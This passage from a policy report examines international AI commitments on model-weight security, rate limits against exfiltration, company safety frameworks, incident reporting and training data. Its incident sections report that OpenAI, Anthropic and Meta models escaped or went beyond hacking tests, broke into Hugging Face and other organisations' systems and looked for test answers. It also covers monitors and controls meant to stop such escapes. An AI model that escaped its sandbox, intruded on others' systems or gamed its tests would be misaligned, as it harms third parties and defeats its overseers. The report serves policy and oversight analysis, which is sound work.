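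The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for interpreting the two agreements. RAND excludes insider threats from SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The Seoul and Hiroshima clauses both mention insiders, so on RAND's scale they point towards SL3, whether or not the drafters intended this. However, neither text requires insider safeguards to be effective, so a company could claim to have them with only a training video and a reporting hotline.

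RAND says the defences it lists for each level are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it leaves others to decide which models need which level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder one of the most capable states if it had made the weights a priority. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had reached SL4. They would probably agree more at SL2 or SL3, which is one argument for starting there if governments ever want a common international level.

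### What a limit on outgoing data can do

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are large. An engineer can memorize a model's basic design, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights can slow a thief down.

If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief copying them out at 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take about 116 days, which would give the security team much more time to notice it.

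The rate limit has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. If a hundred servers each hold a copy of the weights and can each send 100 kilobytes a second, a thief can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in 28 hours again. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their original size by rounding them would lose some quality but cut the 116 days to 29.

Limits on outgoing data also restrict what customers can receive. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows roughly 17,000 words of plain English a second, at about six bytes a word. That is plenty for one machine but far too little for a service with millions of users. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm legitimate use. The experts may have disagreed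 partly because they had different systems in mind, since a limit that would ruin a public service might hardly be noticeable on a machine that only stores finished models. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits at SL4, where it no longer trusts software for critical protections.

Anthropic has adopted a related control. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. A company could sensibly combine this control with a speed limit, since blocking traffic restricts where data can go and a speed limit restricts how much can go there. Anthropic announced the change alongside a tool that blocks attempts by its own models to escape or exploit their test environments. RAND's five classes of attacker are all groups of people, but a model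 that can run code inside its developer's network is in much the same position as an employee. The safety goals that Anthropic (2026) set in February included a plan to analyse internal records for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Human insiders can get around a limit on transfer speed. An administrator might raise it, or copy the weights to a drive and walk out. RAND also lists extortion and planting a spy as a job applicant. For SL5, it proposes transfer rules so strict that even people with approved access could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. A limit also fails to protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a less protected machine.

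A limit on outgoing data also does little to prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. A million answers of a thousand words each come to about six gigabytes, which a rival could collect in 17 hours under a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. The traffic would also look normal, because the company sells answers to its customers. Distillation is less useful to the rival than theft, because the rival still has to pay for training and gets a model that imitates the original on the subjects the questions covered. But it can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to the weights.

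Most of the available defences limit the number of queries from one account or filter suspicious queries, and RAND lists both at SL3. A determined rival can get around the limits by opening more accounts. The experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible such attacks on AI models were, or would become. Neither of the two agreements covers distillation. The Hiroshima Code extends protection to algorithms, servers and datasets, but not to the answers a model sends to paying customers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes channels for developers to report distillation attacks to a designated government agency. These reports would help a government see how common the attacks are, but only after they have happened.

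### The EU code's security goal

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to specifying which attackers companies must defend against. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", the EU's legal term for the most capable ones. Commitment 6 starts with a vague requirement for an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. But each signatory must then write down a security goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do soon.

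The signer must then adopt defences that meet the goal. An appendix lists some, which the signer may replace with others that achieve the same aims. If a company has written that its defences should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, a hired team can test them by imitating those attackers and trying to break in. A commitment to "robust" security can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify which attackers the defences should stop.

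State spies are not on the compulsory list of attackers. A company that expects them should add them, but each company judges for itself whether to expect them, so the minimum goal looks roughly like RAND's SL3. A company with good reason to fear SL4 attackers might prefer to leave them off the list to avoid the expense of defending against them.

The code requires companies to protect a model's weights until they release the model publicly or retire it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible for ageing models, since stealing one gives a criminal little that a free download would not. The framework must also improve over time, because the code requires it to be "state-of-the-art", meaning beyond best practice, as METR (2025) note in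 a sample framework for developers.

Article 55 of the AI Act, the legal duty behind the code, requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks, so officials can read security goals that the public may never see. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies.

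The code thus has an answer to all six questions, although it leaves the company to define much of the standard. A fine would also be for breaking the Act, so the Commission would have to argue that the security was inadequate, not merely that the company had missed its own goal. A written goal should make that argument easier.

Nearly all the frontier AI laws and frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require security measures such as protecting weights. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering their cybersecurity practices, according to the law firm ZwillGen, though they may redact their published documents for security reasons. The law holds companies to what they have published, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it includes no systematic way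 to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) views the law more favorably, describing it as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It acknowledges, though, that California needs more capacity to evaluate them. Even with that capacity, if a company is held to its own published promises, its lawyers will want it to promise less.

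### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

METR compared twelve company frameworks in 2025 and found weight security among their common elements. The three best-known frameworks handle it differently.

Anthropic has published a lot of detail, so its retreats are easy to see. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024 the company listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, and the list is still in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, getting approval and confirming the request with a hardware device. Researchers would work with tools that do not access the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights as bait and sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were non-binding,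 but most of them resemble controls in RAND's SL3.

In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. A footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The similar names of ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are therefore misleading, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and ASL-3 no longer covered the most dangerous of them. The new wording may have described more accurately what the defences could do.

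Version 3.0 made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Version 3.0 dropped the pause this implied. Anthropic had also required protection at RAND's SL4 for more capable future models, and the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI. The company remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. The policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, and no logged update had restored the SL4 requirement.

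Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on all the leading developers, so if it stopped to build defences and the others did not, it would fall behind and the world would be no safer. It also cites RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, though a weaker one for withdrawing the promise of SL4, which RAND considers very demanding but does not call impossible.

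Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive on closer study. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them, so the promise had always been conditional. They also prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They still worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. Anthropic did add a promise to try to match any competitor whose protections are more effective, if it has strong evidence of this and the cost is comparable. For security, such evidence will be hard to get because competitors do not publish their defences in enough detail.

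By dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic also seems to contradict paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, in which signers promise that in the extreme case they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their limits. But the introduction to the commitments allows companies to revise their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. Its separate compliance framework, written to meet California's law, still covers the protection of weights.

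OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases its commitments on two thresholds for how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards while it is still in development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, reaching High in biology, cyber or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical.

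By August 2026, OpenAI had announced that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. In the meantime, OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and would recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier work. The advice to testers reduces the risk of a leak through outside access. The monitoring protects other people's systems from the model more than it protects the weights from theft.

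OpenAI also has a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, with a section on managing security risks. Its headings include "systemic risk acceptance determination", a phrase from the EU code, which has evidently shaped how at least one American company writes its commitments.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The framework is easier to judge than the other two because RAND's descriptions of which attackers each level is meant to stop are public. They also show that the starting point is low, since SL2 doesn't cover insiders, while the Seoul commitments Google signed do cover them.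 Google's actual defences may well be stronger than its recommendations.

In July 2026, a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds, which the panel called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A pledge to pause served as a penalty for poor weight security, because a company that could not protect a dangerous model would have had to stop development. Without the pledge, the company only has to explain why it could not protect the model.

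### Scoring the companies

The most quoted figures on compliance with the Seoul commitments come from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, by a watchdog group called The Midas Project. After the deadline of 10 February 2025, the group found that six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had missed at least part of what they promised. The tracker covered whether companies had adopted policies with "red lines" for dangerous models. It did not test any defences, so a company with a good policy could pass despite weak security.

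Wang and colleagues looked at weight security specifically, though for the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Three indicators concerned weights: whether the company described its cybersecurity practices for them, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the relevant staff.

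The average score for weight security was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments, compared with about 54% overall. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each, which leaves one point each for Google and Amazon. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. (One line of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores come to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

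Several of the zeros are less serious than they appear. Some of the companies largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the White House should not have asked them for this commitment. Anyone could download Meta's flagship model at the time, so its weights were not secret, though Meta presumably also had unreleased models. The average would be higher if it included only developers that kept the weights of their best models private, but it would still not be good, since no company earned all three points.

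The 2026 assessments are broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the three, xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. The index grades companies in six domains, from risk assessment to governance, so an overall grade is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a company's weights.

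The best public evidence of how well developers protect model weights is an informed guess. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most frontier developers were finishing security level 2 (SL2) and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no company states this publicly. If the estimate is right, a capable intelligence service could probably have stolen the weights of most leading models at the time, and an employee could probably have done so at some companies.

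Public documents can show whether a company has named an attacker, listed its controls or weakened a promise, and the Anthropic footnote would have gone unnoticed without them. But they are poor evidence of how secure the weights are, and can make security look better or worse than it is. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no published evidence, and a company that guards its weights well might publish none on purpose, because describing its defences helps attackers. The companies had never promised to publish proof, except for public reporting of what their models can and cannot do. A point means a company has described a control, which may or may not work.

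The need for secrecy does not justify disclosing nothing. For each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, apparently without harm, so Wang and colleagues argue that others could disclose more without weakening their security. A spy would learn almost nothing from hearing that a company has an insider-threat programme, but a great deal from the list of employees being monitored. Under Anthropic's policy proposal, which makes a similar distinction, developers would publish an outline of their security programme, test their defences regularly, and share the details with a designated agency on request.

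## Commitments to report and share security incidents

A company that suffers a break-in, or finds that its model has broken into someone else's systems, has information that could help other developers and governments protect themselves. The Paris Call of November 2026 goes further than the earlier summit texts in committing its signers to share such information, but it omits most of the details a company would need to report anything.

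### What a reporting arrangement needs

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons, which is usually voluntary and runs between all parties. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. A company could warn its rivals about a new attack without reporting it to a government, and a government that collects many reports could still lack staff able to respond to them.

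A reporting arrangement needs a definition of an incident so that companies know which events to report. If the definition covers every strange output, serious reports will be hard to find among minor ones, and if it covers only disasters, governments will learn little beyond what is already in the news. The arrangement also needs a severity scale, partly so that more dangerous incidents can have shorter deadlines. A report of an attack on a power grid cannot wait two weeks, but a report of a failed attempt probably can. Early deadlines work best for a short first notice, since the Forum warns that a company forced to explain the cause too soon will send an unreliable report.

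The company also has to know who should receive the report and what the recipient may do with it. Unless the information has some protection, lawyers will advise the company to write as little as possible. Someone must also have a duty to act on the report, for example by warning other likely victims.

### The third commitment of the Paris Call

In the third commitment, policy makers, researchers and developers say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The details that follow are much weaker, as the Dutch government's copy shows.

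| What an arrangement needs | What the Paris Call has | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals", neither of them defined | Signers recognise the value |
| Severity scale | Agreement on how to classify incidents | Signers recognise the value |
| Deadline | "Timely" | Signers recognise the value |
| Recipient | Companies or governments, in any combination; no office named | Signers recognise the value |
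| Protection | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, without retaliation; nothing for companies that report | Governments commit |
| Duty to act | Rapid alerts are "essential" for collective responses | Statement of importance |

The signers recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but they do not commit to doing so, and a government could drop the matter without breaking a promise. The promise of whistleblower channels is firmer, and those channels matter most when a company has decided not to report an incident.

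The reference to precursor signals, meaning warning signs before any serious harm, is more useful than it appears. Most of the reporting categories in the American state laws discussed below apply only after someone has been hurt or there has been a very expensive failure. If the signers ever define this term, it could cover near misses, which are more common than disasters and less harmful to learn from.

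### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The signers had recent examples of such incidents. On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The National (2026), the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agent had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. It said the models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and searched for the answers. OpenAI later added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more such cases in other tests.

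Besides informing the public, OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a spokesperson cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, for which it had worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (summarized in MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

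OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 and 24 July the company found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April. A testing environment run by a contractor, Irregular, had an internet connection that it should not have had, so the models had not forced their way out. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two that it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

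Meta then announced on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Irregular said the cause was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. By late September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

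No international agreement required any of these disclosures. The Hiroshima Code only calls on developers to "work towards" sharing and reporting incidents, and the Seoul companies made a similarly general promise. The Paris Call did not yet exist, and it would have made little difference. Meta has not signed it. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the year's best-known incident, have both signed and so are committed to sharing information, but neither has a stated duty to tell the other anything.

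OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had a private channel for warning each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have used it to warn the others in July, but Anthropic says it searched because of the public announcement. This is only one case, but it is a good argument for public disclosure. If OpenAI had told only the police and regulators, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look, and the organisations whose systems its models had entered since April might still not know.

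### The channels that already exist

Several laws and schemes could have covered these events, but they differ in who has to report.

| Channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber and data-breach laws | The organisation that suffered the attack | A serious breach or disruption of its own systems | Varies; often a few days | National authority, sometimes customers |
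| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | Harm, or an event that could plausibly have led to it | None | None |
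| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | None; sharing is ongoing | Other members |

National cyber laws have the most developed reporting rules. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, organisations in important sectors must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. But these laws put the duty on the victim, who may not know that anything has happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the company that caused the harm held the main evidence in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but OpenAI had to identify whose models were responsible. Developers therefore need a matching duty to report.

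None of the international agreements has incident-reporting rules like the EU's. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, then requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, which explicitly includes the theft of model weights.

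The scope of the EU duty is less clear. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and a stolen test answer is very different from these. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. An escape involving only an internal prototype would therefore be harder to bring under the Act than one that also involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

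OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

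The AI Office can at least request information about incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the Commission's questions in late November. They included where incidents had affected the EU and how many there had been, a figure that a working reporting system should already have provided.

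American state laws barely applied to the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach arguably did not meet all of that category's conditions. KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

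Their main objection is that a company has to report only once it knows whether a model was deceptive or showed a new level of danger, which is often what an investigation is supposed to find out. They would also require companies to report model theft even if no one has been harmed yet, which matters for the commitments on weights. At present, if a foreign state stole the weights of a California developer's best model, this law would not require the developer to report the theft until it had hurt someone.

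The OECD has tried to make AI incident reports from different countries comparable. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, gives governments and companies a shared set of questions for describing an incident. The OECD separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as an incident, and an escape that reached nobody as a hazard. The Paris Call's signers could use these definitions as a starting point for the two terms they left undefined. However, the framework does not require anyone to report, and a common form is of limited use to a company that does not know where to send it.

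A definition can also fail because incidents change. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one system causes one failure, when harm can build up through many interactions between systems. The guidance concerns Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk uses of AI, but a definition for frontier models could have the same gap, and OpenAI's incident involved a combination of models.

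None of the mandatory channels automatically sends a warning abroad. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with countries that have confidentiality agreements with them, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. The G7 also discussed incident sharing in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and a United Nations transcript records Costa Rica proposing compatible incident reporting before the UN's 2027 dialogue on AI.

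### Why rivals hesitate to share

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence against itself. Claims Journal reported that after OpenAI's announcement, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve all relevant documents. In Europe, the law firm Latham & Watkins warns that failing to report can lead to fines under the AI Act, as well as civil claims. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help the reporting company with the regulator, but it may not stop an injured company from suing over the same facts.

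Companies that look for problems also suffer most from publicity. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to announce. After OpenAI's disclosure, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its explanation poor, and AI executives demanded more detail (Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The critics' questions were reasonable, but while reporting remains voluntary, each disclosure invites scrutiny that silent competitors avoid. A mandatory rule would remove some of this disadvantage because every company would have to report, but it would also need to require companies to look for incidents.

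Rivals also have reason to be cautious because competition law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Three of the four defendants take part in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google.

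Sharing security information is quite different from the conduct alleged in the suit. Competitors who agree to slow down make customers wait longer for better products, without any of the companies losing business by waiting. If Anthropic tells Meta that a contractor's test machines are connected to the internet, Meta remains free to build and sell what it likes, and can probably do so more safely. In a 2014 joint statement, the two US antitrust agencies similarly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

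But besides a warning, a full incident report might reveal when a company plans to resume testing or release a model, which rivals should not tell each other. If several companies then agreed to suspend the same tests until they had all fixed the problem, they would be jointly limiting their work, and a plaintiff could cite that agreement as stronger evidence than public speeches. The Forum tries to avoid this by limiting what members share and how they may use it. For example, a recipient can use the information to detect attacks or improve safety tests, but not for general product development. Sending reports to a government office avoids more of the risk, because the office can pass on the warning and leave out the release plans.

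The companies disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. For incident reports, Altman seems closer to right, given the 2014 statement and the Forum's existing agreement. The suit could still discourage sharing even if it fails, since a cautious lawyer will tell a client not to create records of conversations with competitors while it is pending.

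### Confidential sharing and public reporting

Confidentiality protects people other than the company. An early public report can show attackers a weakness that others have not yet fixed, or identify a victim that has not finished securing its systems. Anthropic held back most of its test records to protect the affected organisations. Confidentiality also encourages companies to report small failures. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a formal duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising, but aviation and other industries have had the same problem.

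California's law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. If a model entered the systems of a software company in another country, the company could not learn of it from California's files.

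Public reporting reaches victims and developers who were left off notification lists. It also lets outsiders check the company's account. Arnold and Llerena credit public discussion by researchers, including employees of rival companies, with raising many of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach. For example, OpenAI did not initially say how hard its test environment was to escape, which greatly affects how worrying the escape was. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database preserve press coverage for later comparison, but they can include only information that is already public.

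A staged system would get most of the benefits of both. The developer would send a short confidential notice to an authority and any known victims within days, then publish a fuller account once the people at risk had fixed the weakness. OpenAI voluntarily did roughly this, publishing its technical report 36 days after its first announcement. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice first and details after the event. The rule would need a publication deadline, because a company can nearly always find another reason to delay.

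## Commitments on training data and personal data

The international agreements require almost nothing on training data. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that ignore this rule. But the summaries rarely show whether a particular book, website or medical record went into a model. Companies have even more reason to withhold details of training data than of security incidents, because interest in an incident fades, while a list of training data can help competitors and opposing lawyers for as long as the model is on sale.

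### From collection to deletion

Developers gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. They also download ready-made collections such as the public web archive Common Crawl, buy licences from publishers, and sometimes keep what customers type into their products. Crawlers copy personal details and copyrighted work along with everything else. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and Anthropic has stated in a privacy notice that its crawler follows these files and does not enter password-protected pages. But the file works only if the crawler's operator honours it, and an owner who wants to block AI crawlers while still appearing in search engines has to know the AI crawlers' names.

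The developer then filters the data it has collected, removing duplicates, spam and illegal images. It could also remove instructions for growing pathogens or look for examples that an attacker has planted. Some of these decisions are difficult because a filter that removes dangerous virology also removes text that vaccine researchers would want the model to be trained on.

People often assemble training datasets from older ones and lose track of where individual texts came from. Without a record of a text's origin, a developer cannot tell whether it had permission to use the text, or find it when someone asks for its removal.

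Attackers could copy or alter training data while it is in storage. The model may also memorise passages during training and later repeat them, including personal details such as a phone number. According to its notice, Anthropic trains its models not to repeat personal data, even when a user asks for it. This protects people from most users, but someone who stole the model's weights could try to undo that training.

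Deletion is the hardest step, because removing a file from the training set does not change a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model at great expense, block certain answers, or leave the file out of the next model. Copyright complaints can also get public datasets taken down, as happened with Books3, a collection of pirated books. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that developers rarely explain what they do when a dataset they have used is taken down.

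The table compares how the G7's Hiroshima Code and the EU's July 2025 template for a public summary of training data deal with these problems.

| Stage | Problem | Hiroshima Code | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Personal data and copyrighted work copied without permission | "Appropriate safeguards" encouraged | Crawlers, main websites, respect for opt-outs |
| Filtering | Illegal or dangerous content; planted examples | Data quality, to reduce harmful bias | General description of how the developer removes illegal content |
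| Documentation | Unknown origin | Developers "should seek to enable traceability" | Names of large public datasets; broad descriptions of most other sources |
| Storage | Theft and tampering | Security controls "may include" protecting datasets | None |
| Use | Model repeats confidential text | Suggested testing and training methods | None |
| Deletion | Model keeps what it learned from deleted data | None | None |

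### The data action of the Hiroshima Code

Action 11 of the Hiroshima Code is the only one devoted to data, and it gives general guidance in four sentences. According to the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, organisations developing advanced AI are "encouraged to" manage the quality of their data to reduce harmful biases, and to adopt safeguards that respect privacy and intellectual property. The suggested measures are transparency, training techniques that preserve privacy, "and/or" testing and adjusting the model so that it does not reveal confidential data. The "and/or" means that a developer can follow the advice by testing for leaks, without publishing anything about its data sources.

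Action 11 does badly on the rest of the six questions. Its standard is "appropriate", a word it uses four times, including in the heading. It has no deadline and no consequence for a breach, and nobody is assigned under the Code to check compliance, although the OECD has since set up a voluntary reporting scheme. The wording is also weaker than in action 6, under which organisations "should" protect their model weights. Action 11 uses "should" only for complying with the law, which companies must do anyway.

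National copyright laws probably explain some of this. Japan lets developers train on copyrighted works quite freely, the EU lets copyright owners opt out, and American courts have been deciding the question case by case. The G7 could not have written a common copyright rule without contradicting the law of at least one member. It could still have recommended that developers keep a list of their sources, which is compatible with all three approaches.

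The Code comes close to this in action 1, under which developers "should seek to enable traceability" of datasets and support it with regularly updated technical documentation. A company that did this properly would know where its data came from. But the records are meant to support the company's own testing, and the Code does not call for showing them to authors, regulators or anyone else outside the company. Under action 5, organisations should also disclose their privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and the system's answers, "where appropriate".

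Action 11 links data quality only to bias and does not mention planted examples or dangerous content. The gap is odd because action 1 lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to reduce, and leaving certain texts out of the training data is one way to reduce those risks.

### Personal data in the Council of Europe treaty

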